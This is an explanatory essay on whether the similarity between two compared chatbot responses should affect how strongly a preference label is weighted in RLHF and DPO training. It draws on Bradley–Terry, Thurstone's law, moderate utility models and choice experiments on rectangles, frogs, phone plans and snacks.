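# How the Similarity of Two Compared Outputs Should Affect the Strength of a Preference Signal

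## Pairwise preferences, preference strength and similarity

A pairwise preference is a judgment that one of two options is better than the other. Companies collect many of these judgments to train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A person or an automated judge compares two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and training then makes responses like the chosen one more likely. These methods are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, says the practical reason for using them is that people can pick the better of two answers even when they could not write one as good.

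A single pairwise preference shows which response was chosen, but not whether it was far better or barely better. The dataset also contains both texts, so a computer can measure how much they differ. This measurement could be used, for instance, to give less weight to a preference between two almost identical responses, on the ground that little was at stake. Judging whether this is sound requires distinguishing how different two responses are from how much better one of them is.

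### From two responses to a training signal

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure for collecting pairwise preferences. A language model that already follows instructions generates two responses to a prompt, and a human labeller marks the preferred one. Repeating this many times yields a dataset of triples, each containing a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one.

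*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 samples. Each prompt has two responses, which come from different models in a pool of 17. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-step scale that ran from "much better" for one response, through "slightly better" in either direction, to "much better" for the other, with no step for "equal". Developers often discard these grades before training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) notes that early work with an eight-point scale still reduced each answer to a binary signal. Some pairs are never judged. According to Lambert, the builders of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion from the same family.

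The dataset can then go to a reward model, a model that gives each response a numerical score. Developers afterwards train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, a and b for the two responses, and r(x, a) and r(x, b) for their scores. The probability that a judge prefers a is

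P(a over b | x) = exp(r(x, a)) / ( exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b)) ) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

where exp is the exponential function and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. (Thurstone's older model has a normal curve in its place.) The difference r(x, a) − r(x, b) is the utility gap: how much better a is than b on the scale of value being learned. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

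When the gap is zero, the judge favours each output with probability 0.50. A gap of 0.4 gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 0.60, so roughly 60 judgments in 100 favour a. A gap of 2 gives 0.88. The curve flattens from there, and a gap of 4 raises the probability only to 0.98.

To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss. Let a now always stand for the preferred response and b for the rejected one:

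L(r) = −E( log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ) )

Here log is the natural logarithm and E is the average over the dataset. A pair's term in that average is 0.13 if the preferred response leads by 2, 0.51 if it leads by 0.4, and 2.13 if the model wrongly ranks it behind by 2.

A reward model can learn preference strength from choices that don't record it. Suppose 100 judges compare the same two responses and 60 choose the first. The loss for that pair is lowest at a score gap of log(60/40), about 0.41. With only one judge, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so only the other pairs in the dataset and the limits of training limit the gap. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that standard RLHF therefore depends entirely on generalisation between comparisons to learn how strong a preference is.

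Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. They start from the usual aim of RLHF, which is high reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the language model as it was before preference training. A number β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy under this aim has a known form: multiply the reference probability of each response y by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

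r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + c(x)

where π(y | x) is the probability of response y under the model in training, π₀(y | x) is its probability under the reference model, and c(x) depends on the prompt alone. Since Bradley–Terry involves only differences of reward, c(x) cancels, and the loss becomes

L(π) = −E( log σ( β log( π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ) − β log( π(b | x) / π₀(b | x) ) ) )

If β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 3 and lowered that of the rejected one by 1, the implied gap is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which is the 60% case again. To reach 88%, the difference between the two log-probabilities would have to grow by 20 instead of 4.

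Neither formula includes a term for the importance of a particular pair. Lambert writes that DPO treats every pair "with equal weight". *SP^2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to using a single β for the whole dataset, which includes both safety failures and quibbles over style. *MixDPO* (2026) describes β as the sensitivity of choices to a difference in reward, so using a fixed β amounts to assuming that every annotation was equally confident or decisive.

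### Four quantities that pass for strength

Researchers may mean several things by the strength of a preference. Kaufmann and colleagues define it as the utility gap, which is the quantity a developer would most like to have. If A beats C by 2 and B by 0.4, then B beats C by 1.6, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 83% of judges will prefer B to C before anyone has compared them. Knowing only that A beats both B and C would not tell us how B and C rank against each other. The gap also matters when outcomes are uncertain, since a slight preference for the good outcome may not justify a risk that a strong one would.

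Developers can't observe the utility gap between two responses directly, but they can measure the vote share, the proportion of judgments that favour one response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the vote share is a fixed function of the utility gap, so a share near 50% implies a small gap. In practice, a share near 50% can also occur because the pair is hard to judge or because judges have different preferences.

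Stated strength is an annotator's own report, such as "slightly better" or "much better", and it can differ from the strength implied by the vote share. Suppose three annotators using NVIDIA's scale all rate the same response "slightly better". The unanimous vote on its own would push a Bradley–Terry score towards a very large gap, although every annotator reported a small one. Now suppose two annotators rate one response "slightly better" and the third rates the other "slightly better". The average is a third of a step, which rounds to zero, so the pair is recorded as a tie even though no annotator called it one. Wang and colleagues released such pairs but left them out of reward-model training.

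Dissimilarity, or distance, is how much the two responses differ in content or wording, regardless of their value. Measuring it doesn't require a judge. Distance is also symmetric, so swapping the responses leaves it unchanged but reverses the sign of the utility gap. This means distance can't show which response is better, and could at most give a rough indication of the gap's absolute size.

Response time is another sign of preference strength. Quick answers often go with strong preferences, but some annotators are faster than others and some tasks are more complicated, so Kaufmann and colleagues compare times only within similar groups of judgments, such as those of one annotator. In simulations where they knew the true utilities, their method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model using 61–83% of the data. This is decent evidence that even a noisy proxy for the gap in utility is useful,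 but not that the distance between two outputs is such a proxy.

He et al. set a separate β for each pair based on its "semantic gap". Language models rate the size of the quality difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, and their confidence that the difference is real and the label is right. The product of the two ratings determines where β falls between 0.03 and 0.3, so a magnitude of 0.8 with a confidence of 0.5 gives about 0.14. Despite its name, the semantic gap is much closer to stated preference strength, with models as the annotators, than to dissimilarity. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of chat quality, the method beat a single tuned β on two of four models after scores were adjusted for length.

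### Measuring how different two texts are

The common way to compute a distance between texts is to compare their embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers (often hundreds or thousands of them) that a neural network produces from a text. Networks for this purpose are trained to produce nearby vectors for texts on similar subjects. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two vectors, treated as points. For vectors of length 1, either measure determines the other, because the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity.

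*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) shows by example why embedding similarity scores need care. It takes a statement that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics, and reverses it by changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". A standard embedding model placed the reversal closer to the original (cosine 0.87, Euclidean distance 0.51) than a restatement of the original view in different words (cosine 0.82, distance 0.60).

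Distance can also be measured in more than one way. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the Euclidean distance between the vectors in the reward model's final layer. This distance changes as the reward model learns. Counting changed characters would rank pairs by similarity in yet another order.

### Distance and gap in four kinds of pair

Any combination of distance and gap can occur:

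| | Small utility gap | Large utility gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Close responses** | "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" | Two solutions of 3x + 12 = 3, the same word for word, except that one ends in x = −3 and the other in x = 3 |
| **Distant responses** | Two poems on one theme, with different images and form, equally good | A refusal of a harmful request and a response that fulfils it |

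Benchmarks for reward models contain many pairs like the near-duplicate pair with a wrong sign. Xie and colleagues show two Go programs that should return the largest prime factor of a non-prime number n. The correct program tests whether each divisor j is prime, while the faulty one differs by one letter and tests n instead. Since n is never prime, the test always fails and the faulty program returns 1 for every permitted input, including 13,195, whose largest prime factor is 29.

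Another of their pairs converts grade averages into letters. The faulty program has "E+" where the correct one has "E", which is also a difference of one character, but it harms only students with an average of 0.0. A strict marker would fail the faulty programs in both pairs, but a user would probably mind the earlier error much more, a difference that the number of changed characters can't show.

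Lambert's lecture gives a real example in which two chatbots answered the same request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote neat rhyming couplets about wonder in a small round bowl, and the other wrote looser lines about a three-second memory, fresh flakes and perhaps a castle. Lambert asks which is better but doesn't answer. If a large panel split evenly between them, the Bradley–Terry model would estimate a score gap of zero, no matter how different the poems were.

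Pairs of very similar responses also appear in ordinary use. To illustrate how noisy preference data can be, Lambert's book includes a screenshot of ChatGPT offering two responses with very similar content for comparison.

### What Bradley–Terry leaves out

The Bradley–Terry formula includes the utility gap between two options but not the distance between them. If the gap is 0.4, the predicted vote share is 60% whether the two texts are near-duplicates or have hardly a word in common. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a study of random choice, calls this general property simple scalability, meaning that each option has a position on one utility scale and choice probabilities depend only on those positions. Moderate utility models instead divide the gap by a distance between the options.

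The distance between two responses can still limit the predicted gap in their scores. In the reward models that Xie and colleagues study, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final-layer vector plus a constant, so the predicted gap cannot exceed the length of the weight vector times the distance between the two responses' final-layer vectors. If those vectors coincide, the predicted gap is zero. This bound applies to the network at a given moment and is not evidence about the true gap, since further training can move the vectors of a right and a wrong solution apart.

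A developer who knows the distance between two responses can use it to infer the gap in their value, by assuming that close responses differ little and keeping their scores close together. Whether this works depends on how often close pairs in the dataset resemble the Paris example and how often they resemble the wrong-sign example. The developer can instead use distance to weight the label, by multiplying the pair's loss by some function of distance. This requires no assumption about how much better the preferred response is.

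A weight based on distance can favor either close pairs or distant ones. Xie and colleagues weight pairs in inverse proportion to distance, because they find that ordinary training gives close pairs weak updates even when the reward model has ranked them wrongly. They also grant that a small distance can mark an uninformative near-duplicate, for which a weak update is appropriate. A developer might treat a short distance as a sign of a small preference gap and also discount the label. Or a developer might leave distance out of the loss and pay for more judges or finer labels to find out how strong the preference is.

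## How similarity enters models of choice

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which starts from the fact that a person who compares the same two things many times doesn't always give the same answer. The things could be lifted weights, shades of grey, handwriting samples or children's drawings. Unlike the later Bradley–Terry model, Thurstone's law includes a correlation that can represent how similar the two things are, although its simplest and most convenient version sets that correlation to zero.

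### Thurstone's law

Each time a judge looks at a handwriting sample, it evokes an impression of quality, and the impression varies from one occasion to the next. Thurstone defines the scale of quality so that the impressions of any one sample follow a normal distribution. The centre of this distribution is the sample's scale value, S. Its standard deviation, σ, is the sample's "discriminal dispersion", which is large for an ambiguous sample and small for one that looks about equally good every time. In a comparison, both samples evoke an impression and the judge picks the sample with the higher one. The law connects the scale values to the votes:

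S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √( σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂ )

The left side is the utility gap. The number x₁₂ is the vote share for the first sample, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The remaining quantity, r, is the correlation between the two samples' deviations in the same judgment, a deviation being how far an impression lands from its usual value. Solving for the vote share gives

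P(1 over 2) = Φ( (S₁ − S₂) / √( σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂ ) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. If the judge tends to overrate both samples at once, r is positive and much of the error cancels.

Thurstone gives a reason for r to be positive and another for it to be negative. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both samples, which pushes r up. Contrast pushes it down, because an unusually fine sample can make its neighbour look worse. Neither effect requires the samples to be alike, but shared content would also raise r. Suppose two ten-paragraph answers have nine paragraphs in common, and a judge's opinion of each paragraph varies independently and by the same amount. When the judge overrates a shared paragraph, both answers benefit equally. Nine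 tenths of the variance in each impression is then common to both, so r = 0.9, and only the two paragraphs that differ add noise to the comparison. (This assumes that the judge takes a shared paragraph the same way both times.)

With both dispersions set to 1, the square root becomes √(2 − 2r), and a high correlation makes a large difference to the votes:

| Utility gap | Correlation r | Standard deviation of the difference | Vote share for the better option |
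|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.41 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 87% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 76% |

The similar pair with a gap of 0.5 produces a more decisive vote than the dissimilar pair with a gap of 1, so ranking these two preferences by vote share would put them in the wrong order.

### What Case V assumes away

Thurstone's equations cannot be solved if every pair has its own correlation r. A set of n samples has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair's vote share gives one equation. A separate r for each pair adds as many unknowns as there are equations, on top of the unknown scale values and dispersions. Thurstone therefore assumes a single r for the whole series. Using one sample as the zero point and its dispersion as the unit leaves 2n − 1 unknowns. Five samples then give ten equations for nine unknowns, while four give only six equations for seven.

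Further simplifications lead to what Thurstone labels Case V. It sets r to zero, on the argument that contrast has only a slight effect on complex things such as handwriting and drawings. It also gives every sample the same dispersion, so that

S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂

where 1.4142 is the square root of 2. Thurstone thought the equation suitable for "rather coarse scaling".

Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, showed that Case V works unchanged as long as all pairs have equal correlations, even if those correlations aren't zero. A common r scales √(2 − 2r) by the same factor for every pair, which only changes the unit of the scale. But Case V does rule out a correlation that is higher for similar pairs than for dissimilar ones. For the 87% vote in the table, Case V gives a gap of 1.58, more than three times the true 0.5.

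Bradley–Terry has the same limitation. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, describes Case V as a model in which each option's momentary value is a constant plus independent noise from one normal distribution. If the noise instead follows a double exponential distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the difference between two draws follows a logistic distribution, and the choice probabilities for pairs take the Bradley–Terry form. (Yellott credits this result to Holman and Marley.) In practice, changing the noise distribution hardly changes the probabilities. When both models are scaled to give 76% for some gap, both give 64% for half that gap. For twice the gap, Bradley–Terry gives 91% and Case V gives 92%. By contrast, raising r to 0.9 in the table moved the vote by 23 points.

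So Bradley–Terry, like Case V, assumes the same amount of noise in every comparison. As a model of independent impressions, it implies that a judge comparing a text with a lightly edited copy forms two unrelated opinions of every sentence the two texts share. That is hard to believe, but whether it makes much difference to real choices is an empirical question.

### The rectangle experiment

In 1969 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Edward Russo ran an experiment that held the gap fixed and varied the similarity. Prison inmates in Michigan saw pairs of rectangles on a screen and picked the one with the larger area, with a reward for correct answers. Area stands in for utility here, and the experimenters could measure it. The ten rectangles came in five sizes, and each size had a slim version (five times as high as wide) and a squatter one (1.5 times as high as wide). *Random Choice and Differentiation*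 (He and Natenzon, 2023) reanalyses 3,744 of the choices, in which subjects compared the two middle-sized rectangles, one of each shape, with the smaller and larger ones.

The experiment tested a condition known as independence against the hypothesis that similarity helps people discriminate. Under independence, if one rectangle is chosen over a third more often than another is, it is also chosen more often over any other rectangle. Bradley–Terry implies this, as does any model that places each option at one point on a single scale. If similarity helps, though, a small slim rectangle should be chosen over the slim middle-sized rectangle less often than an equally small squat one is. When the comparison is with the squat middle-sized rectangle, the small squat one should be chosen less often.

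Subjects chose more accurately when the options were similar. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, gives the figures for three rectangles. Two have equal areas but different shapes, and subjects comparing them chose each 50% of the time. The third is slightly larger than both. Subjects correctly chose it 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. Differences in taste can't explain the lower figure, because the same rectangle is larger for every subject.

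Bradley–Terry can't reproduce these vote shares. Taken separately, 85% implies a score gap of 1.73 and 67% a gap of 0.71, although the difference in area was the same. When fitted to all three vote shares, with the same number of judgments for each pair, the model predicts that the larger rectangle beats the similarly shaped one 78% of the time and the differently shaped one 74% of the time. It also predicts that the differently shaped rectangle beats the similarly shaped one 57% of the time, although the two have equal areas and tied in the votes. The similarly shaped rectangle loses to the largest one more often, and the model can fit this only by giving it a lower score. A reward model could likewise underrate a response that annotators mostly compared with slightly better versions of itself.

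### Dividing the gap by a distance

The psychologist Henry Halff proposed a general formula in 1976 that can fit the rectangles. In the moderate utility model, the probability of choosing a over b is

P(a over b) = F( (u(a) − u(b)) / d(a, b) )

where u is utility, d is a distance and F is an increasing function with F(−z) = 1 − F(z). The distance has to behave like distance on a map. It is the same in both directions, it is zero only between an option and itself, and a detour through a third option is never shorter than the direct route. For a given utility gap, a larger distance brings the vote share closer to 50%.

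Thurstone's law is a special case in which F is the normal curve and d is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions. The impressions must not correlate perfectly, or d would be zero. In the ten-paragraph example, d falls from 1.41 to 0.45 as r rises from 0 to 0.9. If d is 1 for every pair and F is the logistic curve, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

Another special case, elimination by aspects, uses lists of features instead of normal curves. Each feature has a weight, and an option's utility is the total weight of its features. The distance between two options is the total weight of the features that only one of them has. Suppose two answers have utilities of 10 and 9. If they share features worth 8, the choice depends on the remaining 2 and 1, and the better answer wins two times in three, or 67%. If they share nothing, it wins 10 times in 19, or 53%, even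 though the gap in utility is still 1.

Models without a distance have trouble explaining an example that He and Natenzon trace to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, and in this version to L. J. Savage. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner then brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for small improvements such as a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the plain bicycle but still can't decide between it and the pony. In a Bradley–Terry model, the near-certain win over the plain bicycle implies a large gap in score between the two bicycles. Since the plain bicycle ties with the pony, the bicycle with the bell should also beat the pony easily. The moderate utility model allows the child's hesitation because the bell's small advantage has a large effect when the options are close together, like the two bicycles, and little effect when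 they are far apart, like a bicycle and a pony.

The pattern also appears in real choices. Female túngara frogs choose mates by their calls, and the biologists Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan recorded their choices among three male calls. Call B won 63% of the time against A, and A won 84% of the time against C. Bradley–Terry multiplies these odds and predicts that B would win 90% of the time against C, but the frogs chose B in 69% of those trials.

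He and Natenzon show that the moderate utility model can fit choice data if and only if the data satisfy moderate transitivity. This condition says that if a beats b and b beats c, each at least half the time, then the probability that a beats c must exceed the smaller of those two probabilities, unless all three are equal. Suppose that a beats b with probability 0.6, and b beats c with probability 0.8. Moderate transitivity then requires a to beat c with probability above 0.6. Weak transitivity requires only a probability of at least 0.5, while strong transitivity, which Bradley–Terry satisfies, requires one above 0.8 (Bradley–Terry itself predicts 0.86). The frog data satisfy moderate transitivity, since 69% is above 63%, and so do the rectangle data.

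The smaller probability sets the limit because of the no-shortcut property of distance. The utility gap between a and c is the sum of the gaps from a to b and from b to c, while the distance between a and c is at most the sum of the corresponding distances. The summed gap divided by the summed distance lies between the two original ratios, so the ratio for a against c can't fall below the lower of them. He and Natenzon also prove the converse, that whenever the choice probabilities over a finite set of options satisfy moderate transitivity, some utilities and distances reproduce them. With five options, moderate transitivity permits fewer than one in 17 of the rankings of choice probabilities that weak transitivity permits.

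The converse guarantees that some distance fits the choices, but the researcher constructs that distance from the choices themselves, and it need not be a ready-made measure such as the distance between two embeddings. Somewhat encouragingly, He and Natenzon find in the frog data and in an experiment with lotteries that the order of the distances implied by the choices matches the order of ordinary geometric distances between measured attributes. However, those options have only two attributes each, such as the speed and attractiveness of a frog's call, and it is less obvious which attributes of a page of prose to measure.

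### Phone plans, delayed payments and lotteries

Shubatt and Yang (2024) ran a stricter test in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, fixing the formula for distance in advance for three kinds of choice. They propose that a comparison is difficult when it forces people to weigh advantages against disadvantages. Their distance is the sum of the absolute differences in value on each feature. They call the gap divided by this distance the value-dissimilarity ratio.

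Suppose one option has features worth 10, 7 and 9, and another has features worth 3, 15 and 5. Their totals are 26 and 23, so the gap is 3. The features differ by 7, 8 and 4, so the distance is 19 and the ratio of gap to distance is about 0.16. If the first option's features were instead worth 3, 14 and 9, its total would still be 26, but its features would differ from the other option's by only 0, 1 and 4. The distance would then be 5 and the ratio 0.6. The model predicts fewer mistakes in the second comparison, even though the gap is still 3.

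If one option is at least as good on every feature and better on some, the gap equals the distance and the ratio is 1, its maximum, no matter how far apart the options are. Very different options can therefore be easy to compare if all the differences favor the same option. A difference that doesn't affect value, such as a harmless change of wording, adds nothing to the distance, so Shubatt and Yang's distance measures something much narrower than dissimilarity between texts.

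The phone-plan experiment gives the cleanest evidence. Participants in an online survey chose between plans with two to four kinds of cost, such as the device price, a monthly fee and a data charge. They chose for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and the cheaper plan was always the right answer. Half could expect a bonus based on how much money a randomly selected choice saved. Each person made 50 choices, and ten problems came up again to test consistency. Shubatt and Yang collected an average of 37 choices on each of 662 problems.

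When one plan was close to being better on every feature, people chose the wrong plan about 5% of the time. At the lowest ratios, the error rate was about five times as high, and people contradicted their earlier answers more often and reported less confidence. Smaller differences in cost between the plans are unlikely to explain this, because the difference took only two values across all the problems. Controlling for it also left the relationship between the ratio and the error rate unchanged.

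The results for payments and lotteries point in the same direction. Participants chose between sums of money at different dates in 1,097 problems. The lottery data come from earlier studies and cover nearly 10,000 problems and more than a million decisions. Errors are harder to interpret here because the right choice between $40 in two months and $100 in three years depends on the person's preferences. Shubatt and Yang therefore estimated a typical participant's preferences and counted departures from them as errors. For delayed payments, the error rate rose from about 5% at the highest ratios to 50% at the lowest. Some of these departures could reflect differences in patience, although the pattern was similar when Shubatt and Yang estimated each person's discount rate separately.

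Their model explained 72% of the variation in choice rates between lottery problems, against 59% for cumulative prospect theory, the leading behavioural model. For delayed payments, the figures were 89% and 79%. The advantage almost disappeared for phone plans, where the better version of their model explained 36% and the leading alternative 34%. A combination of the two explained 42%, so each accounted for some variation that the other did not.

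Together with the rectangle results, this is good evidence that similarity can make comparisons easier when the utility gap stays the same. It is weaker evidence about judgments of chatbot responses, because responses don't come with their features already listed and priced, as phone plans do. Someone comparing two answers to a medical question first has to decide what the features are, and annotators may disagree about which of them matter.

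### When closeness also shrinks the gap

A common-sense objection is that two nearly identical options usually have nearly the same value, so people should find it harder to choose between them and votes should drift towards 50%. The experiments avoid this problem by holding the gap in value roughly fixed, but it is not fixed when a language model generates two responses to a prompt.

He and Natenzon address the objection in *Random Choice and Differentiation* by splitting the difference between two options into two parts. The vertical part, v, is proportional to the utility gap and has a sign. The horizontal part, h, contains the rest of the difference and has no effect on which option is better. In their model, which is a moderate utility model with a particular kind of distance, the choice probability is

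P(a over b) = F( v / √( v² + h² ) )

Increasing v in favour of one option makes the choice easier, and increasing h makes it harder. In the rectangle example, the larger of two slim rectangles becomes easier to identify as their areas diverge. Changing the shape of one rectangle while keeping both areas fixed also increases the distance between them, but makes the larger one harder to identify. He and Natenzon estimate the horizontal difference, h, at 0.053 for a pair of the same shape and 0.269 for a pair of different shapes, about five times as much.

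Under the formula, shrinking v and h by the same factor leaves the vote share unchanged, even for near-duplicates. With F as the normal curve, v = 1 and h = 2 give 67%, and so do v = 0.001 and h = 0.002. That can't be right for human judges, who can miss a difference as small as one altered word. He and Natenzon's fit to the rectangles includes a fixed error in every comparison, which they attribute to the rectangles' positions on the screen. The 0.053 for pairs of the same shape consists entirely of this fixed error.

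A simple calculation combines the cancellation of shared content with a limit on perception. Let the utility gap equal the distance d, so that closer options really do differ less in value. Let the noise that comes from the options' differences have a standard deviation of d as well, so that it shrinks along with them. Then add independent perceptual noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which stays the same however close the options are. Variances of independent errors add, so the vote share for the better option is

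Φ( d / √( d² + 0.01 ) )

The last column of the table gives the utility gap implied by each vote share under Bradley–Terry. Its units differ from those of the true gap, so only the ratios within each column are comparable.

| Distance and true gap | Total noise | Vote share | Gap inferred by Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 84% | 1.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.316 | 83% | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.141 | 76% | 1.15 |
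| 0.05 | 0.112 | 67% | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.1005 | 54% | 0.16 |

Without perceptual noise, every row would show 84%. With it, votes stay fairly decisive until the difference becomes hard to perceive, and then the vote share falls quickly. Between d = 1 and d = 0.1, the true gap shrinks to a tenth, but the vote share drops by only eight points and the inferred gap by less than a third. Common sense is therefore right about the bottom row but unreliable for the middle rows. The noise level of 0.1 is arbitrary. A judge with software that highlighted the changed words would have less perceptual noise, so the votes would remain decisive at smaller distances.

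At d = 0.1, a single judgment still favors the better response 76% of the time. A developer who wants a label's weight to reflect its reliability would therefore give this pair only slightly less weight than one at d = 1, while a developer who wants the weight to reflect how much is at stake would give it a tenth as much.

The calculation also assumes that the gap shrinks in proportion to the distance, which fails when two solutions are nearly identical but one has a sign error. If the gap stayed at 1 while the distance fell to 0.1, the formula would put the better option about seven standard deviations ahead, and practically every judge would choose it. But a real annotator might not notice the minus sign, and would then choose at random even though the difference matters a great deal.

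## Why votes alone cannot separate a small gap from a hard comparison

In Thurstone's law and in the moderate utility model, a vote share depends on both the utility gap and the difficulty of the comparison. But a vote share is a single number, so nobody can work back from it to both. Suppose that 87% of judgments favour response A over response B. Thurstone's law fits this result in more than one way, and so does a population of people who never hesitate:

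| Situation | Utility gap | How often one judge's two answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| The responses are similar (correlation 0.9) | 0.5 | 77% |
| The responses are unrelated (correlation 0) | 1.58 | 77% |
| 87% of people always prefer A and 13% always prefer B | Differs from person to person | 100% |

A developer who weights labels in proportion to the gap would give the unrelated pair about three times the weight of the similar one. If tastes differ, there is no single gap to use. Suppose the 87% who chose A prefer it by only 0.1 each, and the 13% who chose B prefer it by 2. The average gap then favours B by 0.17, although A wins the vote.

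Collecting more votes only makes the 87% estimate more precise. Asking the same judges again helps, as the last column shows, because people with settled tastes give the same answer each time. People who remember their first answer also repeat it, which spoils the test. But even repeated questioning can't distinguish the similar pair from the unrelated one, because a judge is equally inconsistent about both.

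### Mixed tastes that look like hard comparisons

The evidence for comparison difficulty often consists of vote patterns across several pairs that Bradley–Terry can't fit. In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, the economist Shuhua Si shows that mixed tastes can produce many of the same patterns. In one example, from an experiment by John Clithero, 31 people chose between snacks. KitKat beat M&M's with 84% of the votes, M&M's beat fruit snacks with 58%, and KitKat beat fruit snacks with 61%. If every snack had a position on one utility scale, KitKat should have beaten fruit snacks with more than 84%.

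Perhaps two chocolate sweets are easy to compare, while chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. Or perhaps some people like chocolate and others like fruit. Si gives a set of rankings that fits all three shares, and for 31 people it works out as follows:

| Ranking, best first | People |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 18 |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 7 |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 5 |
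| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 1 |

Nobody in this population finds any comparison difficult.

Si tests three kinds of model, from most to least restrictive: simple scalability, moderate utility and weak utility. Both moderate and weak utility divide the gap by a measure of difficulty, but only weak utility allows A and C to be very hard to compare when each is easy to compare with B. Si then asks whether a mixture of people who each fit a given model could have produced the pooled votes.

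For three options and simple scalability, the test is short. Anyone with a ranking of A, B and C must agree with at least one, and at most two, of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". Agreeing with all of them, or with none, would mean going round in a circle. The average number of agreements in any population therefore lies between 1 and 2:

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

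Si proves that the same limits hold when people choose with some randomness, as long as each person has a single utility scale. The snack shares sum to 0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 1.81, which is within those limits.

The túngara frog data also pass, with a sum of 1.78, so the pooled choices could come from females with different tastes in calls. The sum for Tversky and Russo's rectangles is 1.68. Lasting differences in perception could explain those votes, though differences in taste can't. For example, the pooled votes would show the same pattern if tall shapes looked bigger to some people and squat shapes looked bigger to others.

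Suppose the vote shares are 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C. The shares for A over B, B over C and C over A then sum to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, which no mixture of people with single utility scales can produce. Some comparisons must therefore be harder than others, and if everyone finds the same one hardest, Si's conditions pick out A against C. But moderate utility can't produce these shares either, since it requires A to beat C more than 90% of the time. Mixing people who each follow moderate utility doesn't help, because with three options the sum must still lie between 1 and 2. Only weak utility fits, and its measure of difficulty doesn't behave like a distance, so these shares aren't decisive evidence for the role of similarity.

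Si extends this result to sets of up to five options. If the model already allows tastes to differ, adding distance-based difficulty doesn't let it produce any new vote shares. So pooled votes on five or fewer options cannot show that distance matters, however many people vote. With six or more options, pooled votes can distinguish the two explanations.

Mixed tastes can also produce a pattern that comparison difficulty cannot. Among Clithero's subjects, M&M's beat fruit snacks, fruit snacks beat Reese's, and Reese's beat M&M's, each with 58%. A single person with steady utilities would never produce such a cycle, no matter how hard the comparisons were, but groups with different rankings can. (With 31 people, 58% is 18 votes to 13, so chance could also have produced this cycle.)

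### How strong the evidence for mixed tastes is

Si checked every set of three, four and five options in Clithero's data and in an experiment on images. The image experiment had 40 reference pictures with 15 distorted versions of each. For each of 4,800 pairs, 40 people said which image looked more like the reference. The table gives the percentage of sets that each explanation failed to fit:

| Data | One scale for everyone | Moderate utility | Weak utility | Mixed tastes only |
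|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks, sets of three | 41.8% | 10.7% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Snacks, sets of five | 99.0% | 57.7% | 26.4% | 0% |
| Images, sets of three | 29.8% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Images, sets of five | 92.6% | 24.6% | 7.3% | 0.7% |

A model can fit well because it fits almost anything, so Si also calculated what percentage of all possible combinations of vote shares each model can fit. With five options, mixed tastes can fit 4.8% and weak utility can fit 11.7%. Mixed tastes fit the real data better than weak utility despite being less flexible. But moderate utility, in which difficulty is a distance, can fit only 0.5%. Mixed tastes can fit about ten times as many combinations, which makes their better fit than moderate utility's much less impressive.

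Sampling error also makes the models of a single chooser more likely to fail. A share based on 31 or 40 votes has a standard error of eight or nine percentage points, which is enough to break a transitivity rule by chance. The snack data also pass the mixture test easily. Each person answered each question once, so if each person's answers are consistent, the pooled votes are a mixture of rankings by construction. Even someone who answered by flipping a coin would rank three snacks consistently three times out of four.

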